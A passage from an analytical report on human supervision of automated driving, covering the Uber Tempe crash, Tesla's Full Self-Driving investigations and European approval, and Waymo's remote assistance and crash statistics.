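Removing the one-second pause would have made little difference on its own. The car's software limited how fast braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching the 7 m/s² limit would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Even if the car had started braking immediately within those limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph. The software needed to detect the danger sooner or brake much more sharply.

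Volvo's system might have both braked for Herzberg and warned the operator. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, and its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but its result is supported by a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

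### What the investigators blamed

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her video service account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap before the crash.

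It also listed three failings by Uber: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system too little because it usually works. Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed.

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely looked at the footage. Managers were supposed to check it at random, but the company could not document how often they did, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds. If she did the same on earlier trips, a supervisor could have noticed by watching a few minutes of video.

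Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB found that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet.

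A second operator might not have seen Herzberg either, since the job involved looking at a laptop. The NTSB also suggests that a colleague reminds the driver of her duties. That benefit seems more important here, because few people would stream television at work beside a colleague whom their employer encourages to report them.

### A careless operator or a badly designed job

There is strong evidence that the operator was careless. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and Arizona law forbids drivers from watching a screen. The show started about three minutes before the car reached public roads, so boredom on that trip can't explain why she put it on. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but according to the tablet's records, she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

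An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The lower figure starts from when the car left a curve, 243 feet from the crash site, because drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their lane. That estimate looks slightly cautious, since the car could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet with full braking, which leaves about 2.5 seconds.

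Footage from the car makes the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited at night could see considerably further. In a police re-enactment, a driver spotted an officer with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. That result is less persuasive, because the driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for.

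Her colleagues' conduct is part of the evidence that the job was badly designed. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber usually checked footage only after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number was probably higher. The NTSB also cites research showing that people monitor automation poorly. In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote, "Automation performs remarkably well most of the time and therein lies the problem."

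Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then blaming the supervisor. But the operator could be at fault for streaming a show while Uber was also at fault for relying on operators not to. The laboratory research doesn't fully excuse her, because Mackworth's volunteers missed signals while they were trying to watch, whereas she had set up a distraction in advance.

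The 18 other operators matter more than the laboratory studies for a company deciding whether to rely on this kind of supervision. A more careful operator would probably have saved Herzberg, but replacing one person would not have fixed a job in which operators kept using their phones and managers seldom checked.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology's reputation.

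One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Operators aren't always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

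The Tempe crash fits that pattern. Within days, news programmes were repeatedly showing video of the operator looking down, and the local police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault". The courts later treated the operator and the company very differently:

- In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and said police should investigate the operator further, as Fortune (2019) reported.
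- Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal.
- In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). If she completed it, the court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour.

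Elish's concept fits the operator's own conduct less well because it requires limited control, and Vasquez had a clear view, working brakes and enough time to use them. But she had no control over the disabled Volvo system, the suppressed braking, the late alert or the decision to send her out alone. Several people at Uber could also have prevented the crash, so her punishment is a poor guide to who could have done so.

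### Supervising the supervisors

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two operators in each car. The driver now only had to watch the road and take over when needed, while the other operator handled the tablet and helped watch the road. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who checked the video in response to these reports rather than monitoring the driver continuously.

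It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two hours. Previously, operators could drive for up to ten hours, with a required break after 4.5 hours. The new limit is still much longer than the 30 minutes after which detection fell in Mackworth's experiment.

General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, also had two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019). In July 2018, Pennsylvania issued guidance that asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either two operators or one with enhanced training. Officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. By November 2019, every developer testing in the state was using two people.

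A second person helps less if both people tend to miss the same hazards. If each notices 60% of hazards and their misses are independent, together they notice 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). The gain is smaller if both relax because the car has driven well all morning.

The NTSB said Uber's changes "begin" to address the company's poor oversight, but the NTSB report gives no figures on whether operators became more attentive or caught more failures. Early results would have been hard to interpret anyway, because Uber had restricted testing to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020.

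The changes to the car have more evidence behind them. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, removed the one-second pause and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. The software also began to keep an object's history when its classification changed. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was Uber's own simulation of a crash its engineers had already studied, so it doesn't show how the software would handle a different surprise. Volvo's emergency braking, the kind of automatic response Bainbridge recommended for fast failures, offers some protection against other surprises too.

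## Tesla's supervised driving software

Tesla owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which makes it a very large test of continuous supervision by ordinary people. Customers in the United States pay $99 a month for the software. They do much the same job as the operators Uber paid to watch the road, but without the three weeks of training those operators received.

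FSD steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets. It changes lanes, takes exits, responds to traffic lights and goes round roundabouts. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, and the software now relies only on cameras to detect the road. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for European regulators, describes the software as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. Engineers therefore can't find the situations it will handle badly by reading a list of rules.

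FSD is a Level 2 system, which means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road at all times and remains responsible for the driving. The level indicates who is responsible, not how capable the software is. The same software could be Level 2 in a customer's car and a higher level in a taxi if the company took over the driver's responsibility.

### How the car checks attention

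A camera in the cabin watches the driver, and a sensor in the steering wheel detects the force of the driver's hands. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings, ending with an instruction to take over immediately. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows to a stop. This is better than Uber's arrangement before the Tempe crash, when managers had footage of their operators but rarely watched it.

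A camera can detect where drivers are looking, but not whether they have noticed that the car is about to make a mistake or whether they will act in time.

Tesla's evidence that its customers pay attention is similarly limited. The car had warned the driver about inattention in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America. The low rate could mean that drivers were attentive or that the monitoring was lenient. Tesla also found that over 90% of drivers in Europe checked a mirror, window or screen before a lane change, but those drivers were in its engineering test cars.

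Tesla's publicity has also made it less clear what the driver must do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, listed 15 public statements in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and asked whether they were accurate. When an owner asked about texting while FSD was driving, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." He also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the steering wheel. Yet Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision. NHTSA asked the company to list every activity it considers acceptable for a driver using the system.

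### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA has two open investigations into FSD, one of which concerns crashes in poor visibility. That investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes. By March 18, 2026, when NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, it included nine, one of them a fatal crash in November 2023. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, and lists six more crashes for engineers to examine.

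FSD includes a system meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until just before impact. In further crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own view, based on its analysis, is that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the problem with glare, and NHTSA has asked for the test results.

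NHTSA has also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. There may be a good reason, since people learn to ignore an alert that is often false, but drivers will notice a silent alert only if they look at the screen.

FSD's failures in fog or low sun are more predictable than most in this report, because a driver can see those conditions. An experienced test operator who knew that the cameras struggle in them could take over before anything went wrong. Tesla could also exclude such conditions from FSD's operating domain. Instead, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in a whiteout.

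Even a well-informed driver cannot tell from the glare how much the cameras can still detect. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired the software, or that they were responsible for intervening.

### Sudden traffic violations

The other investigation concerns cars that broke traffic laws. When NHTSA opened it on October 7, 2025, it had 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two main patterns:

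- Cars drove through red lights. Six such cases ended in crashes, four of them with injuries. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop.
- Cars entered lanes of oncoming traffic during a turn, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. Some gave the driver little notice.

A driver supervising Tesla's software may understand that the car is making a mistake and still be too late to correct it. If the car sets off while the light is red, it is moving slowly at first, so an attentive driver can probably stop it. But if it swerves at 40 mph into the path of an oncoming car also doing 40 mph, the gap between them closes by about 36 metres every second. If the driver takes two seconds to notice and react, the cars will be about 72 metres closer together.

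In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately in each crash. If even a fully attentive driver had no time to intervene, replacing customers with professional drivers would not have prevented the crash.

Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem there. The software seems to have failed consistently at that junction, which made the problem easier to find and correct, but no easier for a driver who had never been there to foresee.

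Neither investigation can show how often FSD fails. Many owners who see a mistake never complain, and Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify every relevant crash in the visibility case because of limitations in its data.

Both investigations have moved slowly. In January 2026, Tesla asked for more time in the traffic case because it still had 8,313 records to read by hand, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records another extension in March. In the visibility case, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed either case or obtained a recall.

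### The Dutch approval and UN Regulation 171

European rules are stricter about what a Level 2 system may do. UN Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver and to prompt a driver who seems disengaged to put their hands on the wheel or eyes on the road. It also restricts manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. FSD does not comply, so Tesla applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets a country exempt new technology from existing rules. Ford's hands-free motorway system has the same kind of approval.

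Tesla asked for five exemptions:

- On motorways, FSD may start manoeuvres itself and need not ask for hands on the wheel, provided the cabin camera can monitor the driver.
- The same applies on other roads.
- FSD may start a manoeuvre even when the driver seems inattentive or the car is already giving a warning.
- FSD may corner harder than the regulation permits.
- In certain cases, FSD may exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

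The third request is the most relevant to supervision. A car that waits for an inattentive driver to look up might miss its exit or get stuck in a lane that is about to end, which is a reason to let it proceed. But it would then be changing lanes just when the evidence is strongest that nobody is supervising. At the North American rate of 2.5%, this situation would arise in one lane change out of 40.

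The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved FSD on April 10, 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 18 months of assessment and testing, and concludes that FSD is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. The RDW stressed that FSD "is not self-driving" and that the driver must be ready to take over immediately, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026). The approval therefore depends on whether monitoring enables drivers to catch the software's failures, which cannot be fully determined by testing where they look.

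The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, objected that no public evidence shows a benefit. In a letter to ministers, it cited independent research that found no safety benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. ETSC also pointed out that drivers can set the system to exceed the speed limit.

Nearly a dozen countries followed the Netherlands in approving the software nationally. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. France rejected the system in its current form in July. Germany's transport minister backed EU-wide approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*).

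On October 6, the committee set aside 25 minutes for further discussion instead of holding the vote many had expected, according to Loupia (2026) in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*. The next meeting moved from December 1 to December 7 and then to December 15. The draft agenda for that meeting is the first to mention a possible vote, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. By then, Tesla had renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because regulators were concerned about the old name.

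The decision could affect other manufacturers too. If member states authorise FSD, the European Commission must propose matching amendments to Regulation 171, as ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains.

### Tesla's evidence of fewer collisions

To support its application, Tesla published collision figures for about 70,000 customers in the first five European countries to allow FSD. It compared these with figures for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. The counts in the table come from *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) and cover April 10 to August 24, 2026.

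| Road | Collisions with FSD | Collisions in manual driving | Manual rate divided by FSD rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3 in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km | 5.2 |
| Other roads | 9 in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km | 2.8 |
| All roads | 12 in 102.1 million km | 627 in 1,295.7 million km | 4.1 |

Tesla claims 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving, but this partly reflects where people used FSD. Motorways have fewer collisions per kilometre whoever is driving, and they made up 64% of the distance driven with FSD but only 45% of the distance driven manually. If the FSD cars had collided at the manual rate on each type of road, they would have had about 40 collisions. They had 12, so the fairer figure is about 3.4 times fewer.

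Twelve collisions is also a small sample, so by chance alone the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 6.5. Even the low end would be a large improvement if the two groups were otherwise comparable.

Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving complexity, and that people may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. It argues that separating the results by road type accounts for some of these differences, and says the results are associations, not causal estimates.

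Tesla chose fixed routes in advance for its tests in six European cities, which addresses part of the problem. It reports more than 230,000 tests, each covering a single feature such as a crosswalk or traffic light, with a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. FSD passed 98.9% of the roundabout tests. At that rate, a customer who drove through ten roundabouts a day would see a failure about every nine days, which is rare enough to encourage inattention.

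### Criticism of the figures

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, examined an earlier set of American figures in which Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, concluded that they said nothing useful about whether FSD is safe. His main objections were:

- Tesla compared its cars with an average American car that is more than 12 years old and lacks modern safety features. In the comparison Koopman works through, FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions and the average car 1.5 million, a ratio of 5.9. Against Teslas with active safety features, which went 5 million miles, the ratio was 1.8.
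- Drivers probably use FSD on easier roads and in better weather. If glare makes it switch off, the driver handles the most dangerous stretch, and a later crash counts as manual driving.
- Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- The most violent crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them.

The first objection does not apply to Tesla's European figures, because both groups drove modern Teslas. Its newer North American figures use the same baseline and show 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road. That is a considerable reduction, but far smaller than "seven times". On the third objection, Tesla says the five-second window allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman replies that people can take much longer when a danger surprises them. Nobody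 outside Tesla can say how many crashes fall between 5 and 30 seconds, because the company withholds the details.

A Reuters investigation published on May 28, 2026 raised similar objections. Its reporters interviewed nine workers who had labelled Tesla's driving videos, a former self-driving engineer and eleven independent experts, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*. According to a letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026), Reuters found that Tesla had counted its own crashes in which an airbag went off but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which were milder, although federal figures for airbag crashes were available.

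The video labellers described cars hitting a concrete wall, failing to avoid construction zones and nearly striking children. Their accounts show that such failures happen but not how often, because labellers probably see failures more often than a typical owner does. In June, Reuters also reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data, as ETSC noted. Tesla published its fuller European evidence in September.

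### What supervised miles cannot show

If every criticism of the data turned out to be minor and people did crash a third as often with FSD, that would be a good reason to use it under supervision. It would not show that the software could drive safely alone, because every one of those miles had a driver who could correct it.

If drivers prevent a share d of the crashes that the software would otherwise have had, then

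crash rate with supervision = crash rate of the software alone × (1 − d).

Tesla's European figures put the left-hand side at about 0.12 collisions per million kilometres. Manual drivers on the same mix of roads would have had about 0.40. The table shows what the software's own rate would be for different values of d.

| Share of crashes drivers prevent (d) | Software alone, collisions per million km | Compared with manual driving |
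|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12 | 0.3 times as many |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.6 times as many |
| 70% | 0.39 | About the same |
| 90% | 1.2 | 3 times as many |
| 99% | 12 | 30 times as many |

The same 12 collisions therefore fit software that is three times safer than a manual driver and software that is 30 times more dangerous. The software is as safe as a manual driver if d is about 70%. The detection rates of 70% for radiologists and 59% for Skitka's students come from tasks too different from driving to estimate d, but they suggest that real supervisors' detection rates could be above or below that level.

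The formula ignores crashes that no driver could have prevented, such as being hit from behind at a red light.

To measure d, Tesla could simulate what each car would have done if the driver had not intervened, much as Volvo simulated its braking system in the Tempe crash. Counting takeovers would not be enough, because drivers also take over to choose a different route or to hurry. The simulation's result would depend on how realistically it modeled other road users, who would also have reacted to the car's mistake.

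In its argument to European regulators, Tesla attributes its low collision rates to the combination of the software, the driver's ability to take over and the monitoring system, and says that nobody should judge FSD by its manoeuvres alone. That is reasonable for a product with a driver, but it also means that those collision rates can't justify removing the driver.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched a robotaxi service without drivers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Each car had a paid monitor at first, but Tesla began offering some rides without one in January 2026.

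Gioino (2026) reported in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* that Tesla's robotaxi service had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. The "4x" compares this rate with Tesla's estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Monitors were in the cars for nearly all of the robotaxis' miles, so the crash rate again describes the software and supervisor together.

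We can't tell from these numbers whether paid monitors did better than ordinary customers. NHTSA requires companies to report even minor crashes by automated taxis, but only more serious ones by Level 2 cars. In two of the robotaxi crashes, the car reversed into an object at 1 or 2 mph. Tesla's figures for minor collisions rely on events such as a jolt almost strong enough to set off an airbag, which a bump at that speed would not produce. The "4x worse" comparison is therefore probably unfair to the robotaxis.

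The robotaxis also drove on different roads. They worked in one city, while customers drove much of their distance on motorways. Tesla withholds its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders can't exclude those that another driver caused. In one crash, a bus collided with a stationary Tesla.

Comparing the robotaxis before and after January 2026 would avoid some of these problems. But NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so a list of later crashes alone would not show whether removing the monitors made the service more dangerous.

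On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reported incidents and no crashes in a fleet of about 1,000.

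A passenger who sees a Cybercab heading for a red light cannot brake or steer. If Tesla publishes the miles these cars drive and the crashes they have, those data will measure how the software performs without a driver on board, as Waymo's driverless miles already do for its system.

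## Waymo's removal of the human driver

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In its early tests, a person sat there to supervise. After employees supervised the cars poorly, the company chose instead to limit where the cars could drive, gather evidence that they were safe there, and have remote staff respond when a car's software requests guidance.

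### Google's commuter trial

In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project. Waymo's first-hand account, *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), describes how the volunteers drove to the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the software. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay full attention and knew cameras were recording them.

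The volunteers liked the system, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they didn't watch the road as they had promised. One man turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone while the car was doing 65 mph. Others napped or put on makeup, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said such drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness", as quoted in The Drive's *Google axed autopilot feature after catching drivers sleeping behind the wheel*.

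Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged. It knew of one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 mph, a car travels about 1,600 feet in 17 seconds. Google concluded that getting bored people to pay attention was probably as hard as getting a car to drive itself, so it decided to work only on self-driving. It also wanted to carry people who cannot drive.

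This was a weak experiment. Google's account doesn't give the number of volunteers or how often they looked away, and the company was explaining a strategy it had already chosen. The trial also didn't test attention monitoring like Tesla's. Still, Google had told volunteers it would take the car away if they broke the rules, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*. As with Uber's operators, a camera and the threat of a penalty were not enough to keep volunteers watching the road.

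### The operating domain and the safe stop

Waymo's cars operate at Level 4, meaning the software does all the driving without supervision, but only within a fixed operating domain. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with a limited start in Austin in 2024. Expanding one city at a time let Waymo collect evidence on one set of streets before adding another.

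Before releasing new software, Waymo prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence for each step. Some of the evidence comes from simulation. In one study, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other vehicle. The study tested only crashes that human drivers had already had, so it doesn't rule out new kinds of mistake by the software.

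Restricting the domain works well for conditions that a company can name in advance. Waymo can keep its cars away from snow, just as the invoice company could keep handwriting away from its program. But it can't keep them away from stopped school buses, which might appear on almost any street where the cars are allowed to drive.

If the software can't continue, the car is supposed to find a safe place and pull over, reaching what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Uber's test car in Tempe handed control to its operator 0.02 seconds before impact, but a Waymo car has nobody to hand over to and must stop by itself. This follows Bainbridge's advice that a system should stop itself when stopping is simple and does little harm. That is usually the case on a quiet street, but a car that stops in a fast lane or a busy junction creates a new hazard.

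### Remote assistance

Waymo's cars can also ask people for help. In a letter to Senator Markey (2026), the company's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, explained the process:

1. The car encounters something ambiguous and sends a question.
2. The software keeps driving and keeps working on the problem. In the vast majority of cases, it finds an answer before a person replies.
3. Otherwise, an agent with a certificate for that type of request answers the question or suggests a path.
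4. The software checks the advice against what its sensors detect, then follows or rejects it.

A remote driver steers and brakes over a video link and must react to whatever happens, so even a short delay can be dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds may be enough. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Delay matters less when an agent only gives the car advice, because the car can still brake for a cyclist who appears while the agent is typing.

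Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph. Waymo's closest equivalent is a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

McNamara puts the average time from question to answer at "a matter of seconds", which is too slow to prevent most collisions. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that in Santa Monica in 2026, a student got out of a car in a queue and hurried across the road between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had slowed to about 6 mph by then, The Verge Today reported. The remote agent became involved after the collision, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

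Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drive over four million miles a week. That is roughly 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works. If the cars average 15 mph, which is a guess, about 23 are moving for every agent on duty. Continuous supervision would need at least one person per moving car.

The agents are not engineers. They need a driving licence and a clean driving record, and they must pass a test for each type of request they handle. About half work in the Philippines. A more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions and emergency services. Waymo withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent can return.

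Waymo supervises its cars by exception, which largely avoids the vigilance decrement. However, this depends on how well a car's confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones ("discrimination" in the Princeton tests), because a car with high confidence in a wrong decision won't request help.

Outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on human help. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that the figures are a trade secret.

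### How many miles are enough

With no driver to correct mistakes, a company needs strong evidence that deadly ones are rare, and a clean record provides less than it might seem. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

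In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this rule to self-driving cars. They used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

n = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even if no one died, the record would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate would take ten times as many miles to prove.

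*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the death rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. Waymo would have to drive about 214 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 1.4.

The rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but developers keep changing their software. Miles driven with an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the update didn't introduce a new fault. The miles must also resemble those the cars will drive in future, since a hundred million miles in Phoenix would be very little evidence about driving in snow.

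### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table gives the counts implied by Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not uncertainty in the human figures.

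| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They leave out motorways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. The method comes from peer-reviewed studies, and the latest one Waymo lists is Kusano and colleagues' 2025 analysis of 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

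Unlike Tesla's supervised miles, these had no driver to prevent crashes, though they still include whatever remote assistance contributed.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and independent work reached a similar conclusion. IIHS estimated that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would report to the police than human drivers did, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. Researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, so these figures depend partly on their judgment.

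Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, but this explains very little of why they have fewer injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Other criticisms are harder to dismiss, though none seems large enough to reverse the result:

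- Waymo increases the human injury count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.
- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober person who is paying attention.
- A taxi with no passengers has nobody inside to injure. This can't explain the similar reduction in airbag deployments, since the airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car.
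- The data do not adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night.

Crash rates also miss some kinds of harm. A car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything doesn't appear in them at all.

IIHS's sharpest criticism is that federal crash reporting leaves out mileage. Only Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate for its competitors, including Tesla's driverless service.

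### Whether the record covers deaths

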